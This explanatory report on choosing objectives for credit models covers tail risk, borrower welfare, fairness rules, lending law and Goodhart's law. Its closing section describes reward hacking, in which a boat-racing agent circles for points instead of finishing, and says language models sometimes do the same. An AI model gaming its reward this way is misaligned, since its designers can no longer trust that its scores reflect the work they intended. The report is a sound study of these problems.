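A large book of loans on Book B's terms would lose money in a 1-in-20 year, because its default rate would exceed the break-even threshold of 16.7%. Its mean profit would still be $62,400 per 100 loans, because the long-run default rate is 8%. But over the worst 5% of years, it would lose about $65,000 on average, whereas Book B, whose borrowers default independently, earns $19,000. These figures assume that the lender still recovers $4,000 from each default. The Basel Committee warns that losses on defaulted loans tend to rise in a downturn, for instance because collateral loses value. If the recovery fell to $2,000, the large book would lose about $66,000 in a 1-in-20 year instead of $26,000.

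The results depend heavily on the correlation. The Basel Committee uses 0.15 for home mortgages, 0.04 for revolving credit such as credit cards, and between 0.03 and 0.16 for other consumer loans, with lower values for riskier borrowers. Its formula gives about 0.04 for a consumer loan with an 8% chance of default. At that correlation, 13% of borrowers default in a 1-in-20 year and 21% in a 1-in-1,000 year, so a large book on Book B's terms would remain profitable in the 1-in-20 year. The committee derived its consumer correlations by working backwards from large banks' own capital estimates and from supervisors' records of past losses. These correlations are averages across many banks, and one lender's borrowers could be much more strongly correlated.

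The capital rules give each loan its own charge, which seems to contradict the example of the two applicants. The Basel Committee wanted a charge that did not depend on the bank's other loans, because assessing every loan against its actual portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. It explains that essentially only models with a single shared factor allow this, and it calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks. The *IRB approach* chapter of its current rules still calculates the charges this way.

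When the assumption fails, as it does for Book C, the 2005 formula can badly underestimate losses. For 100 consumer loans, each with a 5% chance of default and a 60% loss if it defaults, the formula gives about $101,000 to cover expected and unexpected losses in a 1-in-1,000 year. Book C loses $600,000 in a 1-in-20 year. The committee leaves the bank and its supervisor to deal with such concentrations separately.

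### A study that minimised value-at-risk

In *Minimizing the Value-at-Risk of Loan Portfolio via Deep Neural Networks*, Wang and Du (2025) tested a tail objective on 244,720 three-year loans from LendingClub. One neural network predicted each loan's chance of default, and another predicted when a defaulting borrower would stop paying. Wang and Du used these predictions to simulate 10,000 possible outcomes for a portfolio of 40 loans, then looked for the division of money among the loans that gave the lowest VaR. They tested the method on 2,000 portfolios drawn at random from loans they had held back. The figures below are annualised losses as a share of the money invested.

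| Method | 95% VaR | 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts in each loan | 0.474 | 0.651 |
| Minimise 95% VaR | 0.375 | 0.581 |
| Minimise 99% VaR | 0.359 | 0.619 |
| Minimise 95% CVaR | 0.299 | 0.665 |

Minimising 95% VaR reduced it by about a fifth compared with investing equal amounts. Minimising CVaR reduced 95% VaR further, which fits Rockafellar and Uryasev's argument that CVaR is easier to optimise. But minimising 95% CVaR made the 99% VaR slightly worse than investing equal amounts did, and minimising 99% VaR directly reduced it less than minimising 95% VaR did. Only 20 of the 2,000 test portfolios lie beyond the 99% mark, so the 99% results may be partly due to chance.

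Wang and Du's simulation assumes that loans default independently, and their test could not show how much harm this assumption does. Each test portfolio is a random mix of loans from the whole dataset, so the 2,000 "scenarios" differ in which loans they contain, but none simulates a recession that hits every loan at once. The study therefore shows that the method can reduce the risk of unlucky picks, which matters to someone who holds only 40 loans, but not that it protects against a downturn.

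Assuming that borrowers default independently could lead a lender with a tail objective to choose the wrong book. If Book C's borrowers defaulted independently, each with a 5% chance, the book would earn about $48,600 on average in its worst 5% of years. A lender that simulated the books this way would rank Book C above Book B on both mean profit and CVaR.

### Why tails are hard to learn

A lender with twenty years of records has only one year in the worst 5%. There is a 36% chance that Book C's employer would survive all twenty years, in which case the book's estimated CVaR would be −$120,000, a profit. If the employer failed once, the estimate would be a $600,000 loss, so one year of data would reverse the choice between Books B and C. More loans would not help much. A lender that made 100,000 loans over those twenty years would know a lot about individual borrowers, but it would still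 have seen only twenty states of the economy.

Mulumudi and colleagues prove general versions of both problems. Their bound on the error from learning with CVaR is inversely proportional to the size of the tail, and they show that no method can achieve a better rate without stronger assumptions. Using the worst 1% of losses instead of the worst 5% makes the bound five times as large. If losses have a finite variance, it takes roughly 25 times as much data to bring the bound back down. They also show that when extreme losses are common enough, one observation can change which option looks best, even if the true difference between the options is large. A lender cannot lose more than it lends, so the most extreme versions of these results do not apply to it, but it still has few bad years to learn from.

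CVaR also does not protect against kinds of disaster missing from the estimated distribution. Löhr and colleagues describe 5% CVaR as the worst average loss that can result from reweighting the possible outcomes, with no outcome weighted at more than 20 times its estimated probability. A crisis with an estimated chance of 0.1% can therefore count as if its chance were 2%, but one with an estimated chance of zero still gets no weight.

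Löhr and colleagues propose considering every probability that is reasonably consistent with similar past cases, then choosing the prediction whose worst result is least bad. Suppose 5% of similar past borrowers defaulted, and the lender considers every default rate that would produce those records with at least a tenth of the probability that a 5% rate would. With 1,000 similar borrowers, the highest rate it considers is 6.6%, and with 20 it is 22%. Löhr and colleagues report that the method avoided catastrophic decisions in their experiments with little loss of average performance. The method deals with uncertainty about each case's probabilities, but a lender would still have to estimate how its borrowers' defaults are related. The Basel Committee requires banks to add stress tests, in which staff describe a possible crisis and calculate whether the bank would survive it. These tests can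 cover events that have never happened, but only those that someone thinks of.

The lender also cannot see part of the tail, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) calculates how much this matters for the worst 5% of a model's prediction errors, measured by squared error. The method requires a limit on how far the odds of default among refused applicants can differ from the odds among approved applicants with the same recorded facts. If approved applicants of some type default 5% of the time, a limit of 2 allows a rate between 2.6% and 9.5% for refused ones. In the earlier example, the people the loan officer refused would have defaulted 25% of the time, which requires a limit of at least 6.3. The lender cannot find the right limit from its own repayment records.

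Mansouri applied this to 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans with known outcomes. Among the approved loans, a model trained with extra weight on defaulters had the lowest tail error of the three models tested, at 0.661. Among all applicants, it had the highest, at 0.813, compared with 0.805 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for a boosted model (one that combines many small decision trees). This reversal appears even if refused and approved applicants with the same recorded facts default at the same rate. The result relies heavily on extrapolation, because none of the 180,903 applicants with recorded credit scores below 660 received a loan.

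In a separate test, Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes of completed loans and then compared pairs of models on their worst 5% of errors. With a suitable limit on the odds, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the remaining ambiguity when the outcomes were chosen for their effect on the tail, and 16% when they were chosen at random. A lender could decide which missing records to look for in the same way, but loans that no lender made have no records to find.

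All of these results concern the tail of prediction error, not the tail of money lost. A default adds 0.96 to the squared error if the model predicted a 2% risk and 0.72 if it predicted 15%, but a Book B lender loses $6,000 either way. Mansouri also notes that a model predicting 50% for everyone has a squared error of 0.25 in every case, so its tail error is lower than that of any of the fitted models, though it would be useless for choosing borrowers. The measure also doesn't show whether the large errors all occur in the same year.

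### The case for and against

Choosing Book B over Book C costs $21,600 a year in average profit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who bears the loss and what else they own. A lender with $300,000 of capital needs to accept the lower profit to stay in business. An investor with small stakes in a hundred lenders, each dependent on a different employer, has less reason to accept it. About five of the lenders would fail in a typical year, but the average profit across all hundred would usually be within about $16,000 of $84,000. The Basel Committee accepts a version of this argument. It does not require banks to hold enough capital to survive the loss of every loan, because losing every loan is highly unlikely and holding that much capital would be economically inefficient.

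A limit on tail risk can also shut out people who are good risks. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a mainstream bank that maximises profit subject to a value-at-risk (VaR) limit. Two groups of borrowers are equally profitable on average, but the bank overestimates how much the minority group's results vary.

Suppose that lending to the minority group earns $60,000 a year on average, and the bank accepts at most a 5% chance of losing more than $40,000. If yearly profits follow a bell curve, the bank can lend as long as it believes their standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) is below about $60,800. The true figure is $50,000, which would make the chance of such a loss only 2.3%. But the bank believes it is $70,000, which implies a chance of 7.7%, so it refuses the whole group. It then gets no repayment data from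 the group, so it never corrects its belief. A subprime lender that charges 30% more has a higher average profit, so it can meet the same limit even with the same mistaken belief, and the group is left with its more expensive loans.

Bouyamourn and Tolbert propose a temporary subsidy. In this example, a payment of about $15,000 a year would bring the bank within its limit. As repayments came in, the bank's estimate would fall towards $50,000 and the subsidy could end. They say the same reasoning holds for CVaR, so switching to that measure would not remove the trap.

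This model is theoretical and does not estimate how often such traps occur. It assumes that banks learn only from their own loans, although real lenders can often see how people repaid others. It also adds the two groups' standard deviations, as if their bad years always coincided. If the groups' results were less correlated, lending to both would spread the bank's risk, and the limit would exclude the minority group less often. The subsidy is temporary only because the bank overestimates how much the group's results vary. If they really varied that much, the bank would need the subsidy every year.

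Limited liability strengthens the case for a tail limit, because a lender's owners can lose no more than they put in. Suppose the owners supply $100,000 of the $1 million lent in Book C and borrow the rest. If the employer fails, they lose $100,000 and their creditors lose $500,000. The owners' expected profit is 0.95 × $120,000 − 0.05 × $100,000 = $109,000, compared with $62,400 from Book B. Limited liability more than doubles Book C's advantage for them, from $21,600 to $46,600. If they supplied only $50,000, their expected profit would be $111,500.

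A tail limit does little about this if the lender applies it to the owners' losses, since Book C's CVaR would then be only $100,000. The limit has to apply to the full $600,000, and the owners have no financial reason to choose such a limit. The Basel Committee describes capital as protection for a bank's debt holders and acknowledges that banks have an incentive to hold as little as possible. Its rules therefore require banks to hold enough capital that losses should exceed it only once in a thousand years on average.

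## Whose interests does the objective count?

All of the lender's criteria so far count only money that the lender gains or loses, not what a loan or a refusal does to the applicant. A Book B borrower who repays adds $1,200 to profit whether the loan bought a van that doubled their earnings or they had to sell a van to repay it. A refused applicant counts as zero, even if they lost a job because of the refusal. A lender can add these effects to its objective, but it has to estimate them first, and repayment records contain little information about them.

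### Why benefit is harder to learn than repayment

Repayment is an outcome that the lender can eventually observe in its records after making a loan. The loan's benefit to a person is a causal effect, Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is some measure of the person's life, such as income, if they get the loan, and Y(0) is the same measure if they don't. The lender could observe Y(1) for the people it approves and Y(0) for the people it refuses, but never both for the same person.

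Comparing borrowers with refused applicants does not show how much the loans helped. Suppose that a year after applying, borrowers earn $3,000 a month and refused applicants earn $2,000. The loans may have had no effect on income, because the lender probably approved people who already earned more. If the lender instead decides some applications by coin flip, the approved and refused applicants in that group start out alike on average, and a later difference between them estimates the average benefit. Random approvals can also correct for selective labels, as described earlier, but that requires only the repayment records of the people approved. To estimate benefit, the lender must also follow up with the people it refused.

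*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports such a trial, run with a Nigerian company that lends through a phone app. The company automatically approved a random half of 46,937 new applicants and applied its usual credit-score cut-off to the rest. First loans averaged about $15, at 15% to 22% interest a month. About three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 applicants by phone. Among people below the cut-off, automatic approval raised an index of well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. Most of the improvement came from fewer symptoms of depression. The trial ruled out large increases or decreases in income. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern.

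These borrowers gained even though 23% of borrowers in the sample defaulted at least once, so a high risk of default does not mean a loan will hurt the borrower. But the survey may have come too early to measure the full cost of the loans, because borrowers still owed 46% of the credit they had received.

A model also has to predict which applicants will benefit, so it needs more than the average effect of a loan. If researchers split a trial's participants into halves and compare the effect of a loan in each, the standard error of the difference is about twice that of the overall effect, and reducing it to the same size takes about four times as many people. In the Nigerian trial, the estimated benefit was larger for unemployed people and for people with low credit scores, but these differences were generally not statistically significant.

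In *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2023) gave larger loans to randomly chosen Egyptian businesses. The average effect was small, but a model using psychometric data identified some owners whose profits rose substantially and others whose profits fell. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the experiment, owners in the bottom quarter also cut their wage bills and reported worse mental health. The loans were profitable for the lender overall, so this harm did not show up in its accounts.

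### What targeting profit does to access

Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026) used randomised loan approvals in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia to estimate what would happen if small-loan lenders used machine learning to target profit (*Profits and Social Impacts*). The applicants were all close to the lenders' usual approval thresholds, according to Altiorem's summary of the research. The researchers predicted the profit on each loan and calculated the results of lending only to the most profitable third. They then tried a "balanced" policy of lending to the most profitable third within each fifth of the income distribution, which kept the mix of richer and poorer borrowers about the same.

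| Lender | Gain in profit margin from targeting | Gain under the balanced policy | Estimated effect of targeting on borrowers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.4 points | 3.6 points | +18% (standard error 31) |
| Philippines | 8.6 points | 5.5 points | +47% (standard error 37) |

In Bosnia, the models could not reliably predict which applicants would be profitable. In the other two countries, targeting would have excluded more women and more lower-income households. The balanced policy would have avoided much of the shift away from poorer households, but given up about half the gain in South Africa and a third in the Philippines. It sets no quota for women, so it would protect them only to the extent that their incomes were lower.

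The income estimates are too imprecise to show whether profit targeting helps or hurts borrowers. A rough 95% range runs from a 43% fall to a 79% rise in South Africa, and from a 26% fall to a 120% rise in the Philippines. The same trials gave useful evidence about profit because every loan produces a repayment record. Altiorem infers that lenders will get better at finding profitable borrowers faster than at finding borrowers who benefit.

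### Adding borrowers to the objective

A lender that has estimates of both profit and benefit can combine them in a weighted sum. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, analyse the rule of approving an applicant whenever

(1 − α) × predicted profit + α × predicted benefit ≥ 0

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. They prove that if both predictions are calibrated, no other rule based on those predictions achieves more of one aim without giving up some of the other. Changing α traces out the Pareto frontier, the set of policies with that property.

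Rolf and colleagues also prove that returns diminish along the frontier, so the first improvements in borrowers' welfare cost the lender the least. On Book B's terms, a loan to an applicant with a 16% chance of default earns the lender $48 on average, and a loan to one with a 17% chance loses $24. If the first loan would harm its borrower and the second would help, refusing the first and approving the second costs the lender only $72 on average. In a study of about 40,000 YouTube videos, Rolf and colleagues found that a recommender could substantially raise the average quality of the videos it promoted with almost no loss of viewer engagement.

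*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) applies this rule to the Nigerian trial. It measures benefit with the well-being index and predicts both profit and benefit from the applicant's credit score. Profit rises with the score, but gains in well-being are clearest among applicants with low scores. The paper estimates that giving up 0.1% of profit would raise average welfare by 11%, and giving up 1% would raise it by about 61%. Moving from α = 0.1 to α = 0.5 would cut profit by 27% and raise welfare by almost 300%.

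The direction of this result is plausible, but the exact figures deserve little weight. They compare predicted profit with predicted welfare, and the paper does not test the new lending rule on other applicants. The rule also depends on differences in benefit between people with high and low credit scores, which the original trial could not establish with confidence. The percentage gain in welfare is hard to interpret because it is measured from the point of maximum profit, where the paper estimates that average welfare is below zero. The paper's measure of profit also leaves out the fixed cost of making a loan, which could be large relative to $15.

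A weighted sum also requires someone to decide how much profit a unit of well-being is worth, either by fiat or by asking people to compare outcomes. Because it adds up individual benefits, large gains for some borrowers can outweigh serious harm to others, as they could in Egypt.

### How a constraint implies a price

The alternative is to maximise profit subject to a minimum total benefit for borrowers. The minimum implies a value for a borrower's benefit, even though the lender doesn't have to state one. Suppose a lender with Book B's prices has five groups of 100 applicants and knows, in dollars, how much a loan would help or harm each group.

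| Chance of default | Profit per loan | Effect on borrower | Profit given up per $1 of benefit if the lender reverses its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $840 | +$400 | no reason to reverse |
| 10% | $480 | −$300 | $1.60 |
| 15% | $120 | −$600 | $0.20 |
| 18% | −$96 | +$320 | $0.30 |
| 20% | −$240 | +$480 | $0.50 |

A lender that maximises profit approves the first three groups. It earns $144,000 and leaves borrowers $50,000 worse off in total. If it must leave borrowers at least $20,000 better off, the cheapest step is to refuse the 15% group, which costs $12,000 in profit and brings the total benefit to $10,000. The next cheapest is to lend to about 31 people in the 18% group, which costs $3,000 and provides the other $10,000. The lender then earns $129,000.

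Raising the minimum by another dollar would cost the lender $0.30, which economists call the constraint's shadow price. A lender that maximised profit plus 0.30 times borrowers' benefit would make the same decisions about the other four groups and be indifferent about the 18% group. The shadow price rises with the minimum, from $0.20 if borrowers must break even to $0.50 if they must gain $50,000.

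Weights and constraints can lead to different decisions when conditions change. Suppose the lender's loss on each default rises from $6,000 to $7,000. A lender that values each dollar of benefit at a fixed $0.40 would have approved the whole 18% group before the change but now refuses it, so total benefit falls from $42,000 to $10,000. A lender with the $20,000 minimum still makes some of those loans, but the last dollar of benefit now costs it $0.86 instead of $0.30. A constraint therefore suits a harm that the lender must prevent at almost any cost, while a weight suits a benefit that is worth providing only at a low cost.

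The balanced policy in Athey and colleagues' study constrains who gets loans, at a cost of 3.8 points of the South African lender's profit margin. Anyone who would impose it must think that keeping the income mix is worth that much.

### Objectives that miss their target

A common proposal for protecting a disadvantaged group is to require equal approval rates across groups. Rolf and colleagues show that maximising profit under many such fairness rules is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of profit and a second term. For equal approval rates, that term is in effect a bonus for each loan to the group the lender would otherwise approve less often. The bonus is the same whether or not the loan helps the borrower, so the rule can lead to loans that harm borrowers.

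*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies this using credit scores, which rise when a borrower repays and fall after a default. Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default removes 200. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of default is below 20%. Now suppose that in a disadvantaged group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 10% chance of default and 80 have a 30% chance. A lender with Book B's prices approves only the 20 lower-risk applicants, who gain 25 points each on average, so the group's average score rises by 5 points.

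If the lender approves 60% of a much larger group, a rule of equal approval rates makes it lend to about 40 more people in the smaller one. Their scores fall by 25 points on average, and the group's average score now falls by 5 points. The lender loses $960 on each of these loans, so it is acting as if it received a $960 bonus for each one.

Liu and colleagues also examine a rule that equalises approval rates only among people who would repay. Either rule can raise or lower the group's average score, and in some cases only equal approval rates lower it. Profit maximisation never lowers it in their model, but they assume that every loan that profits the lender also raises the borrower's expected score. A lender that recovers most of its money after a default can profit from loans that harm the borrower.

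Equal approval rates are less likely to do harm if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because some of the extra loans then go to people it should have approved. The model also predicts only one step ahead. In the simulations of repeated lending in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), equal approval rates temporarily harm the advantaged group but eventually leave both groups better off. This is consistent with the one-step results, because a rule can do harm at first and good later. Whether a fairness rule is the best policy in the long run depends on the task and the starting conditions.

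Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on the lender's lost profit. In the example, this would favour loans to anyone with a default risk between 16.7% and 20%, who would gain points on average while the lender lost money. But a credit score is only a rough measure of welfare. The Nigerian borrowers felt better off after three months, though a measure based on repayment would have counted many of their loans as harmful.

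A convenient measure can badly distort an objective meant to help people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined widely used medical software that selects patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future healthcare costs as a proxy for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

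The model predicted costs well, as its designers intended. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it was equally accurate for Black and White patients, so checking its accuracy for each group would have found nothing wrong. A better target would measure illness, but illness is also a proxy, because the programme's purpose is to help patients. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that selecting patients by need assumes that the neediest benefit most. A very sick patient whom the programme cannot help would rank above a less sick one whom it could keep out of hospital.

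### Who should choose the objective

One view is that a lender should maximise profit within the law. Its supporters can argue that borrowers know their own circumstances and would not apply for loans they expected to hurt them. Refusing profitable applicants because a model predicted they would be unhappy would overrule their judgement on weak evidence. In the Nigerian survey, 94% of respondents said they did not regret borrowing from the company. But the Egyptian results seriously weaken this argument, because business owners who wanted larger loans could still end up worse off with them.

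Others hold that lenders owe borrowers more than this, especially when a small loss of profit would prevent a large harm. The microfinance industry grew out of a more optimistic version of this view, which *What Win-Win Lost* (Morduch and Ogden, 2024) describes as the belief that lenders could and should make a profit while serving poor customers. Evidence on the benefits is more modest. J-PAL's *Microcredit impacts and limitations*, a review of seven randomised trials, found no increase in average household income, but no widespread harm either.

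Good intentions may also change little if they are not part of the objective that staff work towards. Karlan, Osman and Zinman (2023), in *Dangers of a Double-Bottom Line*, studied two Philippine banks that wanted to lend more to the poor. The banks added a poverty questionnaire to their loan applications. They told randomly chosen loan officers that the questionnaire served the bank's social mission and should not threaten their performance pay. Telling officers this brought in no additional poor applicants and may have led to worse loans, apparently because it left them more confused about what the bank would reward. The researchers suggest either including social results in staff evaluations or keeping social programmes separate from ordinary lending.

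A third position is that regulators should set a constraint and let lenders maximise profit within it. If restraint is voluntary, a lender that gives up profit may lose business to one that doesn't, and a shared constraint addresses this problem. It also lets a publicly accountable body decide how much profit lenders should give up. But regulators can enforce only what they can measure, and while they can already check approval rates and the income mix of borrowers, estimates of how much each borrower benefits are probably too imprecise to support a binding rule. Regulators could start by requiring large lenders to run randomised trials and disclose the results. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* similarly suggests that a regulator could ask lenders to disclose welfare scores for audits.

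### What the law requires of credit models

Neither the main US fair-lending statute nor the EU's AI Act tells a lender to maximise borrowers' welfare. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age, national origin and certain other characteristics. According to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, federal regulators also applied the law for nearly 50 years to practices that appear neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group, an effect known as "disparate impact".

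The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test from its regulations with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. The rule also restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally or use a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws. A lender whose profit model turned away more women, as targeting would have done in South Africa and the Philippines, might therefore comply with the CFPB's rule but still face a claim in some states.

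Courts may change these rules again. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that a suit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed another on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Lenders are also suing over New Jersey's rule, which the industry argues would push them into race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

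The EU AI Act classes AI systems used to assess people's credit as high-risk. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) lists the duties for such systems, which cover risk management, data governance and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even once they apply, a lender can still choose profit as its model's objective.

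## What goes wrong when an imperfect objective is optimised hard?

Optimising an imperfect objective favours both good models and models that the objective overrates. A modest search usually finds enough good ones to be worthwhile. With a harder search, real results can improve much less than the scores do, and past some point they can get worse.

Goodhart's law is the usual name for this problem. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the popular wording, which is too strong as a general rule: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Many measures remain useful as targets. How much of a measured gain is real depends on where the measure's errors come from.

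### How selection picks out errors

Suppose a lender ranks loans by predicted profit, and each prediction equals the loan's true expected profit plus an independent random error. True profits follow a bell curve with a mean of $600 and a standard deviation of $300. The errors average zero and have the same standard deviation. A loan with a predicted profit of $1,200 then earns $900 on average, because half of its apparent $600 advantage over a typical loan is error.

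In standard units, a loan that scores 2 on the proxy is worth 1. If true value and noise are independent bell curves centred on zero, the general formula is

expected true value = proxy score × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(noise)]

This lender will be disappointed, but it has still picked the right loans, because a loan with a prediction of $1,200 is worth more on average than one with a prediction of $1,100. As Gao and colleagues point out, if this kind of noise were the only problem, true value would always rise with the proxy.

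Heavy-tailed noise is more dangerous because its extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve. For example, if clerks occasionally add an extra zero to an applicant's income, a list of the highest recorded incomes will be mostly typing errors. The table shows the expected true value at each proxy score with bell-curve noise and with heavy-tailed noise of the same variance (a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

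| Proxy score | True value with bell-curve noise | True value with heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed noise, a score of 20 almost always comes from an enormous error, so it is weaker evidence of quality than a score of 2.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the noise is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the cut-off on the proxy eventually brings the average true value of the selected cases back to the average for all cases. "Catastrophic" here means only that extreme selection achieves nothing. If the noise has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected cases instead grows without limit.

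### When people respond to the score

Once people know what a lender rewards, they can deliberately cause errors in its scoring. Computer scientists call the study of this problem strategic classification, a term associated with a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. The paper treats scoring as a game in which the lender chooses and announces a rule, knowing that applicants will then change their recorded behaviour if they gain more than they lose by doing so.

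Suppose a phone-based lender approves anyone who makes at least 50 calls a week. A loan is worth $2 to each applicant, and an extra call costs 10 cents. People who normally make 30 to 49 calls will make enough extra calls to qualify. If the lender anticipates this and raises the cut-off to 70, only people who normally make at least 50 calls will find it worth qualifying. The lender then approves the group it originally wanted, but some of them waste up to $2 on extra calls. The fix also depends on calls costing everyone the same. Applicants with free calls could all qualify, however few calls they normally made.

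Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a more practical version with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their app, modelled on apps that use phone data to make loans, recorded how participants used their phones. To find out how hard each behaviour was to fake, they paid randomly chosen participants to change it. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to change than the variation in call length. Their "strategy-robust" model used these results to give less weight to behaviour that people could easily fake.

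The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for instance, high earners. Revealing the decision rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. With the robust model, the loss from revealing the rule was about 8%. The experiment used cash rewards and traits such as income, not loans and repayment, and people who needed a loan might try harder to game the rule. The figures come from the 2020 version of the study, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) have since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

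Lenders more often keep their rules secret and retrain their models as behaviour changes. In the researchers' simulations, retraining could perform poorly and might never produce a stable model. Secrecy can also conflict with laws that require lenders to explain their decisions. But some responses to a score are beneficial. A student who studies to pass an exam learns something, and a borrower who starts paying on time to improve a credit score becomes a better customer.

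A prediction can also change the outcome, even if nobody tries to game the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. Suppose a lender charges more to borrowers with a higher predicted risk, and the larger payments raise the true chance of default to 4% plus half the predicted chance. If the model predicts 4%, then 6% of borrowers default. After retraining, the model predicts 6%, but 7% default. With further retraining, both figures approach 8%. The model would then pass a calibration check, although half of the defaults result from the lender's pricing.

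Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the predictions affect the data weakly enough and the loss function has a suitable shape. But a stable model need not have the lowest loss. In this example, the expected squared error is 0.074 when the model predicts 8% and 0.040 when it predicts 0%, because cheaper loans lead more people to repay, which makes the outcome more certain. Squared error favours true probabilities only if the predictions do not affect the outcomes.

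### The mortgage models that stopped working

The lender's own staff can also respond to a score. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages that US lenders issued between 1997 and 2006 and then securitised, or bundled and sold to investors. Investors saw some facts about each borrower, such as a credit score, but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. As securitisation spread, lenders had less reason to collect or act on information that investors would never see.

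Rajan and colleagues found that interest rates came to depend increasingly on the reported facts. Borrowers who received loans became riskier than earlier borrowers who had looked the same on paper. A model fitted to predict defaults on loans made when securitisation was low therefore predicted too few defaults later. Its errors were worst for borrowers whose unreported information mattered most. Falling house prices also raised defaults, but the pattern of errors suggests that weaker screening contributed.

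The same would happen to the lender in the earlier example whose loan officer interviewed applicants. The 5% default rate in its records was accurate but depended on the interviews, so a model fitted to those records would predict too few defaults once the interviews stopped.

### A boat that never finished the race

Systems that learn by trial and error can exploit an objective even when nobody intends them to. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its reward was the game's score, which rises when a boat hits targets along the course. The developers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

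Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward by behaving in ways the designers did not want. Today's language models sometimes do it too.

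DeepMind (2020) traces the problem to reward shaping, which gives a learner small rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. One safe form rewards progress and subtracts the same amount when progress is lost, so going in a circle earns nothing, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave a reward on every lap.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a simple mathematical model that even a small reward for an intermediate step can have this effect. In the model, an agent that reaches the final goal then has to spend a long time in a state that gives no reward, so it can get more reward per step by staying at the intermediate stage forever.

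### What happens to things the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. In one example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. True value is the sum of all four. Because the four compete for limited space and attention, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

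Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6.4, for a total of 18.8. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four are at 5. Further optimisation pushes revenue and engagement up to 7.1 each and the other two down to zero. The proxy is then at its maximum, but the total has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start.

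Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under certain conditions. The objective must stay fixed, and the system must keep optimising until it reaches the best possible score or raises the score without limit. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each good brings diminishing benefits and rising costs. At least one omitted good must also be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. A small lender's effect on a borrower may be too limited to meet this last condition. But the direction of the result fits the earlier cases in which lenders optimised profit and the objective omitted the effect on borrowers.

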